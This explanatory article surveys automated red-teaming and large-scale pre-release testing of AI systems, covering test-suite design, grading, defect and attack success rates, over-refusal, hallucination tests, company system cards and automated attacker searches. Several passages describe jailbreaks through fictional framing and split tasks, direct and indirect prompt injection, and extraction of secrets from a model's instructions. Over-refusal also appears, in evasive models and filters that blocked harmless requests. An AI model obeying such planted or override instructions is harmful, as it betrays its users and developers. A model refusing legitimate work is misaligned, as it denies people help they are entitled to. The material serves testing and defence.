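# Automated red-teaming and large-scale testing of AI systems before release

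## What pre-release testing suites are and what they test for

Automated pre-release testing means sending an AI system many test inputs before release, grading the responses, and measuring how often the system fails. Some inputs are hostile, such as a request for help with a crime. Others are ordinary questions that customers might ask, because these systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. A testing suite consists of the inputs, the grading rules and the software that runs them.

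Developers of large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text) run such suites on new models and publish many of the results in a system card, a long report that accompanies the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, staged conversations with software that plays a malicious user, instructions planted in material that the model reads while it works, and factual questions. Businesses that build products on these models can run the same kinds of tests on their products.

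### Models and applications

A model is the trained program alone, which takes in text and produces text. An application is a product built on a model, with its own instructions, data, tools and filters. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, make much the same distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which joins one or more models to data, hardware, software and an interface. Bing Chat, the assistant that Microsoft added to its search engine in 2023, was an application built on OpenAI's model GPT-4. The model or application being tested is called the target.

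Testing the bare model and testing the application each catch things that the other misses. Microsoft explained in a 2023 post about its AI Red Team that early tests on the bare model show what it can do and how people might misuse it, while there is still time to change the model or choose which products it suits. Tests on the application also cover everything around the model. For example, a model can forward a private email only if the application gives it a mail tool, so a test of the bare model would miss that risk.

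The gap between the two levels can be large. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on the same kind of harmful request in two settings. Through the API, which outside developers use to connect their own software, and with no developer instructions, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, where a standing set of instructions (the system prompt) precedes each conversation, the figure was 99.53%. The failure rate was about eleven times as high through the API (5.33% against 0.47%), and developers who build on the API start from that higher rate. For this reason, Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises teams to test both levels, with and without protective measures, and to state in every report which version they tested.

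### Finding failures and counting them

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, by hand or with software. The term comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker against its own organisation, but its meaning has broadened considerably. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found serious disagreement over what counts as red-teaming. They argue that companies and regulators who present it as a solution to every risk come close to "security theater".

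Systematic measurement is separate from red-teaming and means running a defined set of tests to estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs. A skilled tester who gets a chatbot to produce a racist joke has shown that the failure exists, but nobody can tell from one joke whether it happens in one conversation out of fifty or one out of a million. Microsoft's planning guide warns against treating single examples as a sign of how widespread a harm is, and recommends a first round of manual red-teaming before any measurement so that the team knows what to measure. Microsoft's red team passes each issue to a separate Responsible AI Measurement Team, which, according to the company, evaluates how serious a threat it might be.

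OpenAI built an automated test for its image generator DALL-E 3 from the work of human testers, whose open-ended probing had exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts like the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator refused each forbidden request or rewrote it into something acceptable. Ahmad and colleagues describe the resulting evaluation as quick and cheap to repeat.

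Automated red-teaming and large-scale testing overlap. Software that sends thousands of attacks to a model also produces a number, the percentage of attacks that cause a failure. This percentage describes only the attacks in the set, not the chance that a real user will see a failure. How well it matches ordinary use depends on how the testers chose the attacks.

### The kinds of failure

Harmful content is the broadest category. It covers hate speech, glorification of violence, instructions for crimes and anything else a developer's policy forbids. A model can produce such content even when nobody is trying to elicit it. For example, a shop's chatbot might call a customer an idiot when asked about a late parcel.

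Borderline responses are hard to grade because people disagree about what is harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) chose not to define "harmful" and let their testers pick the worse of two responses. Anthropic does set criteria, but many of the failures it counted against Fable 5.1 were borderline. In one, the model refused to name a dose of a drug for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly to find more possible problems, and its suite flagged many such responses even when they discouraged drug use. Some of that 5.33% is therefore advice that a public-health worker might defend.

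A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model that will not write insults about a classmate might write them when the user asks for a scene in a play where one pupil mocks another. A grader can usually tell whether the model refused, but it is much harder to tell whether a response gave any real help towards the forbidden end. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, spent roughly 74 hours testing and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classed one as the legitimate repair of a flaw. It said that in the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that its policy allows individually, and that four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had done the critical part. The exercise could be scored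 as eleven failures, four or none, depending on what counts as a break.

Prompt injection is an attack on the instructions given by a developer or user, and it can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. For example, a cooking assistant is told to discuss only food, and a user tells it to ignore that and write a poem about football. In indirect injection, the attacker's instructions are in an email, web page, file or tool result that the target reads while working, and the user may not know about them. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, a hidden line in the page tells AI readers to end with the word "pineapple", and the assistant does so. Injection is often the easiest of these failures to grade because the tester chooses the attacker's goal beforehand and can pick one that a program can verify, such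 as making a certain word appear or getting an email sent. A grader that looked only for harmful content would miss the football poem, which is harmless.

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, or one that the supplied documents do not support. For example, a museum's assistant might tell a visitor that the museum closes at six when the leaflet it was given lists five. A grader can check such an answer line by line against the leaflet. Without a document, the grader needs a known correct answer, so testers can only use questions that have one. They must also decide how to score a model that declines to guess. Anthropic counts correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately. On questions that the model had to answer from memory, it found that Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5,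 and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Counting only right answers would have shown an improvement, but Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

### The parts of a suite

Suites for all these failures share a basic structure, which a small invented example can show. A railway company is about to release a chat assistant that answers questions about tickets. The assistant's instructions contain a discount code for staff, which customers must not see. (Keeping a secret there is poor practice, but it happens.)

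The company starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker controls, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success. Here the attacker is a customer who can type one message into the chat window and has never seen the instructions, and the attack succeeds if the code appears in the reply. For failures that involve no attacker, a written policy instead states which responses are unacceptable.

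The suite also needs a source of inputs. For example, employees write 40 attacks and a language model rewords each one nine times, for a total of 400 including the originals. Other suites use an attacker model, which is a language model that writes attacks, reads the target's replies and tries again. Others use a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the part of a person through a whole conversation. The target is the finished assistant, with its instructions and filters in place, running where customers can't reach it.

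A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether each response is a failure. The railway company's grader is a short program that searches each reply for the staff code. It flags 12 replies but would miss one that spelled the code backwards, so the number of attacks that succeeded may not be 12.

Aggregation turns the judgements into a figure. The attack success rate is the share of attacks judged successful:

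12 ÷ 400 = 3% per attempt.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives essentially this definition and calls it a standard metric across the field. The metric is a rate per attempt. The 12 successes could come from as few as two of the 40 original ideas or as many as twelve, so the rate per scenario could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

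The defect rate is the share of all graded responses, whether to hostile or ordinary prompts, that break a policy. If the company also sends 600 ordinary questions and three of the replies disclose the code unprompted, the defect rate is (12 + 3) ÷ 1,000, or 1.5%. This is half the attack success rate for the same assistant, and adding more easy questions would lower it further.

The last step is deciding whether to release the system, and no formula settles that. If the railway company had set a limit of 1% in advance, it would repair the assistant, run everything again, and keep the 12 successful attacks as regression tests, which it would rerun after every change. Large developers weigh results less mechanically. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 even though its harmless response rate on the API was lower than the 96.34% of the earlier Claude Opus 5, noting that the claude.ai system prompt closed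 much of the gap. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for its findings.

Available software partly mirrors this division of labour. PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, has five components, according to ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems*: targets, datasets, a scoring engine, attack strategies and memory. People still have to supply the policy at the start and the decision at the end.

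### Why suites must also count refusals

Suppose the railway company tries to reduce its 3% attack success rate by blocking every message that contains the word "discount" or "code". Successful attacks fall from 12 to 2, or 0.5%. But 90 of the 600 ordinary questions were about student and senior discounts, and the assistant now refuses them all, so its rate of over-refusal (declining legitimate requests) is 15%. A suite made up only of attacks would measure only the drop in successful attacks, and would give a perfect score to an assistant that refused everything.

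Ganguli and colleagues found an early example of the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. Of the four types of model they tested, the hardest to attack generated 16 candidate responses and kept the least harmful. They observed that it tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the opposite result. Working as an agent with code and computers, without the live product's extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it refused malicious requests least often.

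Anthropic therefore also tests sensitive but legitimate requests in the same 16 areas and seven languages as the harmful ones. Fable 5.1 refused none of them on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, so the system prompt that sharply reduced harmful responses also slightly increased refusals of legitimate requests.

Anthropic measured these percentages without the additional safeguards that it applies to the live product, so they miss any harmless requests that those safeguards catch. In the same comparison, the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of legitimate requests on the API and 0.59% on claude.ai. But when it was released in June 2026, its live safeguards handed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they triggered, rightly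 or wrongly, in under 5% of sessions. Two months later, the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

### From hand-run tests to automated ones

In early red-teaming, people mostly wrote the attacks by hand. In one of the larger efforts of its time, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and try to make them say something bad. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks, but about 80% came from roughly 50 people, so the collection mostly reflects the habits and imagination of a small group.

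Before Microsoft released Bing Chat, dozens of its security and responsible-AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing the product, in addition to earlier red-teaming of GPT-4 itself. They acted as both ordinary users and attackers, and their findings shaped the measurements and protections that followed.

The automated approach is as old as these exercises. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to test another. The first model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, marked the answers. In the simplest version, the first model just continued a neutrally worded list of questions to ask someone. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. In other runs, the chatbot gave out real hospital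 telephone numbers as its own.

The experiment also showed that the method can produce repetitive questions. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke offence, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. In a comparison set written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated version. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different failures and presented theirs as a complement to manual testing. They also cautioned that a poor classifier could miss whole categories of harm.

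The chatbots in these studies are long out of date, but the reasons hand testing was not enough on its own have only grown stronger. The most obvious is cost. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and at that rate half a million conversations would cost at least $750,000 for one version of one model. Versions also change constantly. A developer may alter an application's instructions in an afternoon, and since nobody can reliably predict how this will affect its responses, Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* tells teams to run the tests again. The same input can also produce a safe response once and an unsafe one the next time, so trying it once reveals little. Finally, testing 16 policy areas in seven languages means covering 112 combinations, each of which needs harmful and legitimate requests in every configuration the developer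 wants to compare.

Human testing has some limits that more money would not remove. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers can suffer psychological harm from spending their days thinking like abusers and reading the results. They also note that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous. They expect automation to take over part of the work, so that human testers can focus on the tasks where they are most useful.

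## Test suites built from policies, templates and simulated users

A company's content policy is usually written in prose. If it forbids extreme violence, for example, people have to decide how violent is extreme, think up situations where the problem might arise, and write rules for marking the responses before anyone can test for it. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Microsoft turned such policies into tests that software could repeat. The target only has to accept and return text, so the same tests can run on a bare model or a finished application.

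### From a policy to a defect rate

Suppose a company has built a story-writing assistant. Its policy allows fights and murders in fiction but forbids extreme violence. Experts on violent content first define the harm, using a severity scale from 1 to 10. A shove in a playground might score 2, a stabbing told without detail 5, and a long description of torture 9. They also write a defect definition, which sets the severity at which a response breaks the policy, here 7 or more. The scale and the cut-off come from an illustration by Magooda and colleagues; the assistant and the other figures are invented. The cut-off depends on the product. For a children's homework helper, the company could keep the same scale and set the cut-off at 3.

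Next, the experts write templates, which are instructions for a simulated user with gaps for the details. In one template, the user might play a novelist who asks for a certain kind of scene in a certain genre and requests more detail in each later message. Sets of parameters fill the gaps, such as a duel in a historical romance or a car crash in a thriller. Four templates combined with 50 sets of parameters make 200 complete roles. The roles don't have to be hostile. In one of the framework's published examples, a user called John tells a search assistant that he has read about some topic and asks to hear more. The topics include a football schedule and a 2007 pickup truck.

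A language model then plays each of the 200 expert-written roles in a conversation with the target. It writes its own messages, partly in response to the target's replies, so one template can lead to very different conversations.

A language model also marks the transcripts. Its guidelines contain definitions of the harm and of a defect, the scale, and some examples that people have already marked. For each transcript, the model writes a score and a reason, and a program extracts the score. The same transcript could get different scores on different runs, so the researchers repeated the marking, for instance five or seven times, and kept the most common score. A transcript marked 7, 6, 7, 8 and 7 would get a final score of 7 and so count as a defect.

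The final step is a division. If 24 of the 200 conversations score 7 or more, the defect rate is:

24 ÷ 200 = 12%.

If another ten conversations score exactly 6, lowering the cut-off to 6 would raise the rate to 17% without any change in the assistant. A defect rate therefore means little without the definition of a defect. It also depends on how accurately the model scores conversations, so the researchers compare its scores with people's for each harm before relying on the model alone.

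### Reading a defect rate

Magooda and colleagues tested the framework on three unnamed models, with GPT-4 as both the simulated user and the grader. The defect rates were 17.7%, 17.5% and 17.1% for violent content, and between 1.3% and 1.5% for sexual content. These rates are weak evidence for the researchers' claim that violent content is more prevalent than sexual content, because the two test sets use different templates and definitions. Each rate depends on how strongly the templates push the target model and where the cut-off for a defect lies.

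Comparing models on the same test set is safer. In the test for reproducing song lyrics, Model 1 had a defect rate of 45.8%, compared with 17.9% for both Model 2 and Model 3. It also disclosed its hidden guidelines in 79.4% of relevant tests, compared with 51.5% and 53% for the other two. The researchers concluded that Models 2 and 3 leaked less protected text and might suit real products better, though their defect rates were lower only for songs and news articles. For books, their rate was 5.5%, compared with 2.75% for Model 1. Models 2 and 3 also had identical rates on songs, books and news, which the researchers took as a hint that the tests might need expanding.

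For this reason, they call every defect rate a relative measurement. Developers can use it to compare two systems, or one system before and after a repair. A rate of 0% means only that the target failed none of the tests in the set. Even for conversations of the same kind as the tests, 200 tests without a defect would not rule out a small problem. If the true defect rate were 1.5%, 200 tests would still find no defects about one time in twenty.

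The simulated user is another source of error because it may not behave as real customers do. If it fails to reproduce how some demographic groups write, the tests will underestimate harm to those groups. The researchers advise treating the measured harm as a lower bound, because missing a harmful response is perhaps worse than raising a false alarm. This is sensible caution, but the actual harm could still be lower than measured. The researchers also saw the grader justify scores by citing passages that were not in the transcript, and such errors can raise the measured rate.

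Their most serious warning is that if the experts' definition or templates are poor, the software still produces a percentage, and nothing in the output shows that anything is wrong.

### Automating the preparation

In the 2023 framework, experts wrote the definitions, templates, parameters and guidelines, and software did the rest. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company has since also automated much of the preparation. Its newer framework starts from a definition of a risk, breaks it down into things that can be measured, generates queries aimed at them, annotates the responses and calculates the metrics. Policy and subject experts remain "in the loop". For the story-writing assistant, software could draft the severity scale and the 200 situations, and the experts could then correct the drafts.

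A company can test for many more risks when experts no longer spend weeks writing each new suite. But the same blind spot can now affect every stage. If the models involved don't recognise some piece of slang as a threat, the generated queries won't elicit it and the annotations won't flag it. The experts are then the main safeguard, and Microsoft's description of the process has no figures for how often they change the software's proposals.

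Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which applies measurement methods from the social sciences to AI, identified "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of models as graders. Microsoft says it based its automated evaluations on the centre's work. It has also released ASSERT, an open-source tool that lets other developers turn written specifications into tests in a similar way.

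The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. About 30% involved agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In each review, an employee answers a short set of factual questions about the product, and software then selects the requirements that apply. The total counts reviews, not test runs. Reviews vary in depth, and a small new feature and a powerful general model can each count as one.

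Microsoft's AI Red Team, by comparison, carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. The team concentrates on new, high-impact technologies, so most releases rely on the product teams' own assessments and on centrally managed measurement. Microsoft applies its review process on a large scale, but the number of reviews doesn't measure how many problems the process caught.

### OpenAI's hard cases

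OpenAI builds its main content tests, the Production Benchmarks, from conversations that real users have had with its products. The company wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that recent models handled its older Standard set almost perfectly, and that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. It therefore planned to stop publishing the Standard results and to report the harder Production Benchmarks instead. Both sets cover several languages, but most conversations in the new one run over several turns.

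According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI deliberately built the benchmarks around difficult conversations, in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The score is the share of responses that do not break the relevant policy. OpenAI runs the tests without system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that can block a response in the live product, to test whether the model behaves acceptably by itself.

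In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models for ChatGPT and published their scores in *GPT-5.6* (2026). The flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.997 on requests about non-violent crime, 0.934 on self-harm and 0.765 on gore. The gore score means that 23.5% of its responses in that test broke the policy. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. To estimate ordinary rates, it began a separate pilot with GPT-5.4 Thinking, based on a broadly representative sample of past conversations.

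Some differences between models come from very few responses. The six models in the August comparison have only three different scores on extremism: 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906. Three, four and five failures in a set of 53 conversations would produce those scores. If the set is that small, Sol's apparent decline from the previous ChatGPT model's 0.943 to 0.906 reflects two more failed conversations. OpenAI reports that the decline is not statistically significant.

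Choosing cases that defeated earlier models also creates a bias in favour of new ones, because the test includes the older model's known failures, while nobody has yet collected the new model's. The fixed set of jailbreaks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an extreme example. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to break its earlier models, then gave the same prompts to old and new models. In the high-risk biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%.

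OpenAI notes that the low scores for older models are expected. It also took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but that attacker was also aimed at the older models. Astra may well be far more robust than Sol, but the gap of 91.5 percentage points is not a fair measure of the difference.

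OpenAI also uses simulated users, mainly for conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. These are hard to test with a single message, since a model may respond well at first and badly after a long exchange. The simulated user reacts to each reply, and the grader checks every message from the target. The published score is the share of messages that comply with the policy. If one reply in a 20-reply conversation is dangerous, 95% of the replies still comply, so the score can be high even when a substantial share of conversations contain at least one bad reply.

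The August version of Sol scored 0.901 on the simulated self-harm conversations, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not see a matching increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

### How a fixed suite wears out

A fixed suite, with the same inputs each time, is the simplest way to follow progress, but it stops being informative once models pass nearly everything in it. OpenAI's tests for indirect prompt injection show how fast this can happen. One set plants instructions in material that arrives through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. The other uses stronger attacks in search results and function calls, the requests a model makes to other software. OpenAI published these scores in July 2026, on a scale where 1.000 is perfect. (Terra and Luna are cheaper versions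 of GPT-5.6.)

| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

Almost all of the improvement on connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and from GPT-5.4 onwards the connector scores no longer separate the models. On the harder set, Terra scored higher than the flagship Sol. Both have perfect scores on connectors, so they would have seemed equally resistant if that had been the only test.

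A perfect score is also harder to interpret. The model may have become resistant to injection in general, or it may have learned in training to spot these particular attacks and others like them. A fixed set of known attacks can't show which is true, and a real attacker can try something new. A saturated set can still work as a regression test, because a fall from 1.000 to 0.95 would show that an update had broken something.

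OpenAI dropped both sets eight weeks later. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, it described them as saturated by recent models, although Sol's last published score on search and function-calling, 0.910, had left room for improvement. OpenAI replaced them with tests by GPT-Red, a model it trained to search for new attacks. Scores on these tests are also close to the maximum. With Astra, the share of indirect injection attempts that the target resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. For direct injection, it reached 99.99%, which OpenAI also calls saturated. Scores this high are easier to compare by their failure rates. The share of indirect injection attempts that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of what it was.

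Gray Swan, an outside company that develops red-teaming tools, tested both models with 1,810 attacks from its own collection, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated attack success rate, counted per scenario with up to 15 attempts at each, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The 8.5% is consistent with the 0.21%, because the attacks were different and an attacker with 15 tries will succeed more often than an attacker with one. But it shows that a model can look almost invulnerable in one suite and still have weaknesses that another suite can measure.

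### Testing for hallucinations

Developers can tell the grader what is true in several ways, and each produces a different kind of test.

The simplest test is a factual question with one short, known answer. OpenAI used SimpleQA, a public set of such questions, to test its models without web access. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. If these percentages are shares of all the questions, the newer model declined to answer about half of them and the older one almost none. Short answers are easy to grade, but people often ask chatbots for explanations or advice, and these longer answers have no single correct version.

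A grader can check each claim in a long answer separately. OpenAI did this with prompts from two public collections, LongFact, which asks for detailed responses about particular objects or broad concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. Its model o3 listed the relevant factual claims in each response, then searched the web to mark them true, false or unsure, in batches of ten. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 by this method. One weakness of the comparison is that o3 was both the grader and one of the models under test. OpenAI compared a similar grader, used on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, with human graders and found that they agreed on 75% of claims.

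When claims are checked separately, errors can be counted per claim or per response. An answer with one false claim out of 20 has an error rate of 5% per claim, but a user might reasonably call the whole answer wrong. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, about a third of 20-claim answers will contain at least one error. The rate per response therefore tends to rise as answers get longer, while a model could lower its rate per claim by padding its answers with obvious facts.

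For the August models, OpenAI reported both rates on three sets of prompts. One set resembles ChatGPT conversations with a lot of factual content, and another has difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The third contains conversations where users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than the older GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three.

OpenAI can use the flagged conversations to test whether a new model repeats the mistake that the user complained about. In the July tests, OpenAI found that Sol repeated such mistakes significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. Fixing known mistakes evidently did not remove most of the others. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so the set would not include, for example, an invented legal case that nobody looked up.

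A groundedness test checks whether an answer follows from the documents that the target received. It suits applications that answer from a company's own files. In Magooda and colleagues' version, a simulated user asks prepared questions, the target gets the relevant files and an instruction to use nothing else, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 5. On 266 examples, GPT-4 gave exactly the same score as human annotators 60% of the time.

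An answer can be grounded in its source and still be false. If a museum's leaflet is out of date, an assistant that repeats the old closing time passes a groundedness test but misleads the visitor. A correct answer can also fail the test, for example if the assistant adds from its training that the museum has a café and the café isn't in the leaflet.

The café example also reveals a fault in the 2023 guidelines' definitions, of a kind that the software can't detect. The researchers describe a score of 1 as meaning that an answer is not grounded. But they instructed GPT-4 to give a 1 to an answer that the document shows to be false, and allowed any whole number from 1 to 5 when the document doesn't settle the matter. Unsupported additions are among the most common hallucinations in such applications, yet under these instructions the café example could get almost any score.

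### What company reports can establish

Company reports are the best source on how these suites work, because the people who built them know details that outsiders can't observe. They also document scale, and can show trends when a company runs old and new models through the same version of a suite. OpenAI does this in its comparison tables, and warns readers not to compare those scores with figures from earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and data change. For GPT-5.6, for instance, OpenAI renamed the violence test "gore" and merged its tests for hate and harassment, so the hate scores in older and newer cards come from different tests.

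Comparisons between companies are weaker still. Anthropic's harmless response rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's score of 0.765 on gore both measure the share of acceptable responses, but readers cannot tell from them which model is safer, because each company wrote its own policies, chose its own prompts and used its own graders. OpenAI also filled its set with cases that its earlier models had handled badly.

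The reports also aren't independent, because the same company trains the model, writes the policy, selects the test cases, runs the grader and decides what to publish. The company can also make honest mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Other people can check HealthBench results by running the test themselves, because it is public, but they can't check results from a private collection of users' conversations.

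Outside testers with early access can fill part of this gap. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, had access from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the system-level classifiers switched off, which let the testers see how the model itself behaved. In a test about evading biosecurity screening, this variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault.

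## Automated attackers that search for failures

Automated attackers read the target's reply, change the attack and try again, as a determined human attacker would. A fixed test suite sends every target the same inputs, regardless of the replies. OpenAI now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to both test and train its models.

### The search loop

Automated attackers run some version of the same loop, in which the software proposes an attack, scores the target's response, and uses the score to revise the next attack. Suppose an attacker model is set up to get the staff discount code from the railway company's assistant. In its first message, it asks for the code, and the assistant declines, which scores 0. In the second, it poses as a new employee, and the assistant confirms that a code exists but doesn't reveal it. A grader that gives partial credit might score this 0.3, so the third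 attempt builds on the second. The short program that searches replies for the exact code would have scored both attempts 0, leaving the attacker no basis for choosing between them.

Attackers can vary the role the user claims, the fictional or historical setting, the language or spelling, and the number of messages they spread a request over. For indirect injection, they can also vary where the planted instruction sits and how closely it resembles the surrounding text.

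Methods differ mainly in how they revise their attacks. A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model instructed to attack. It reads what has happened so far and writes another attempt, but the model doesn't change. An evolutionary search keeps a collection of attacks, rewrites them and retains the more effective versions. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model, making it more likely to produce the kinds of attack that scored well.

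### Prompted attackers at Google

In 2025, Google tested its Gemini 2.5 models by prompting Gemini models to attack them. The attackers wrote in ordinary language and had no access to the target's internal workings. Other Gemini models scored the responses, and the attackers used the scores to improve their next attempts. Google started the searches from its written policies, subjects in the news and past incidents, and obtained thousands of useful examples an hour.

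The attackers also looked for unhelpful answers, which made it harder for a model to score well by refusing everything. Under attack, the rate of dangerous-content violations fell from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the rate of unhelpful answers fell from 8.9% to 6.1%. For the smaller Flash models, unhelpful answers fell from 8.1% to 6.6% between versions 2.0 and 2.5, but dangerous-content violations rose from 25.2% to 26.9%.

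Google compared three ways of searching for indirect injection attacks. The target was an assistant that could summarise and send emails, and its conversation with the user contained an invented passport number. The attacker sent an email that tried to make the assistant forward the number. Google then tested the best attack from each search on 500 conversations that the search had not used. The table gives the percentage of these conversations in which each attack worked.

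| Search method | What it varies | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | Wording, guided by the target's probability of complying | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | Random text added to a plain request, guided by the same probability | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Wording and imaginary scenarios, guided only by the target's replies | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

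Judged by Beam Search alone, 2.5 Flash would appear about 15 times as resistant as 2.5 Pro. Under Tree of Attacks with Pruning, 2.5 Pro appears more resistant. An attacker who could run all three attacks and choose the best would succeed 53.6% of the time against Flash and 63.8% against Pro, so the models are much closer than Beam Search suggests. A single automated attacker measures resistance only to its own search method, and a low success rate may mean only that the method was poorly suited to the target.

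### Evolving a collection of attacks

A prompted attacker usually pursues one goal at a time. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary method to search for many different attacks at once. Their main experiment used a grid that crossed ten kinds of risk, such as criminal planning, with ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells held one prompt.

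In each round, the software picks an existing prompt at random and chooses a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the cell's kind of risk and then to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the original, the software discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell. The judge repeats the comparison several times, with the order of the answers swapped, and the software fills the cell with the prompt that led to the more unsafe answer. For example, a role-play prompt about criminal planning can lead to a misspelled prompt about fraud. Searches that wrote each prompt from scratch, or rewrote prompts only within their own cells, found fewer successful attacks.

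After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two of Meta's open models, as graded by GPT-4. The figure for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B was 98%. These percentages cover only the prompts left after the search discarded weaker ones, so they are a poor measure of how often attempts succeeded during the search.

Without the step that discards near-copies, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Self-BLEU, a standard measure of shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had started to fill many cells with slightly changed versions of the same effective prompts. A team that looked only at the grid might have mistaken its 100 combinations of risk and style for 100 different weaknesses.

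Samvelyan and colleagues also used the method to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. The grid's three dimensions were topic, question word and question length. A larger model from the same family supplied the reference answers. The search filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch. But it couldn't find mistakes that both models make, because their answers would agree.

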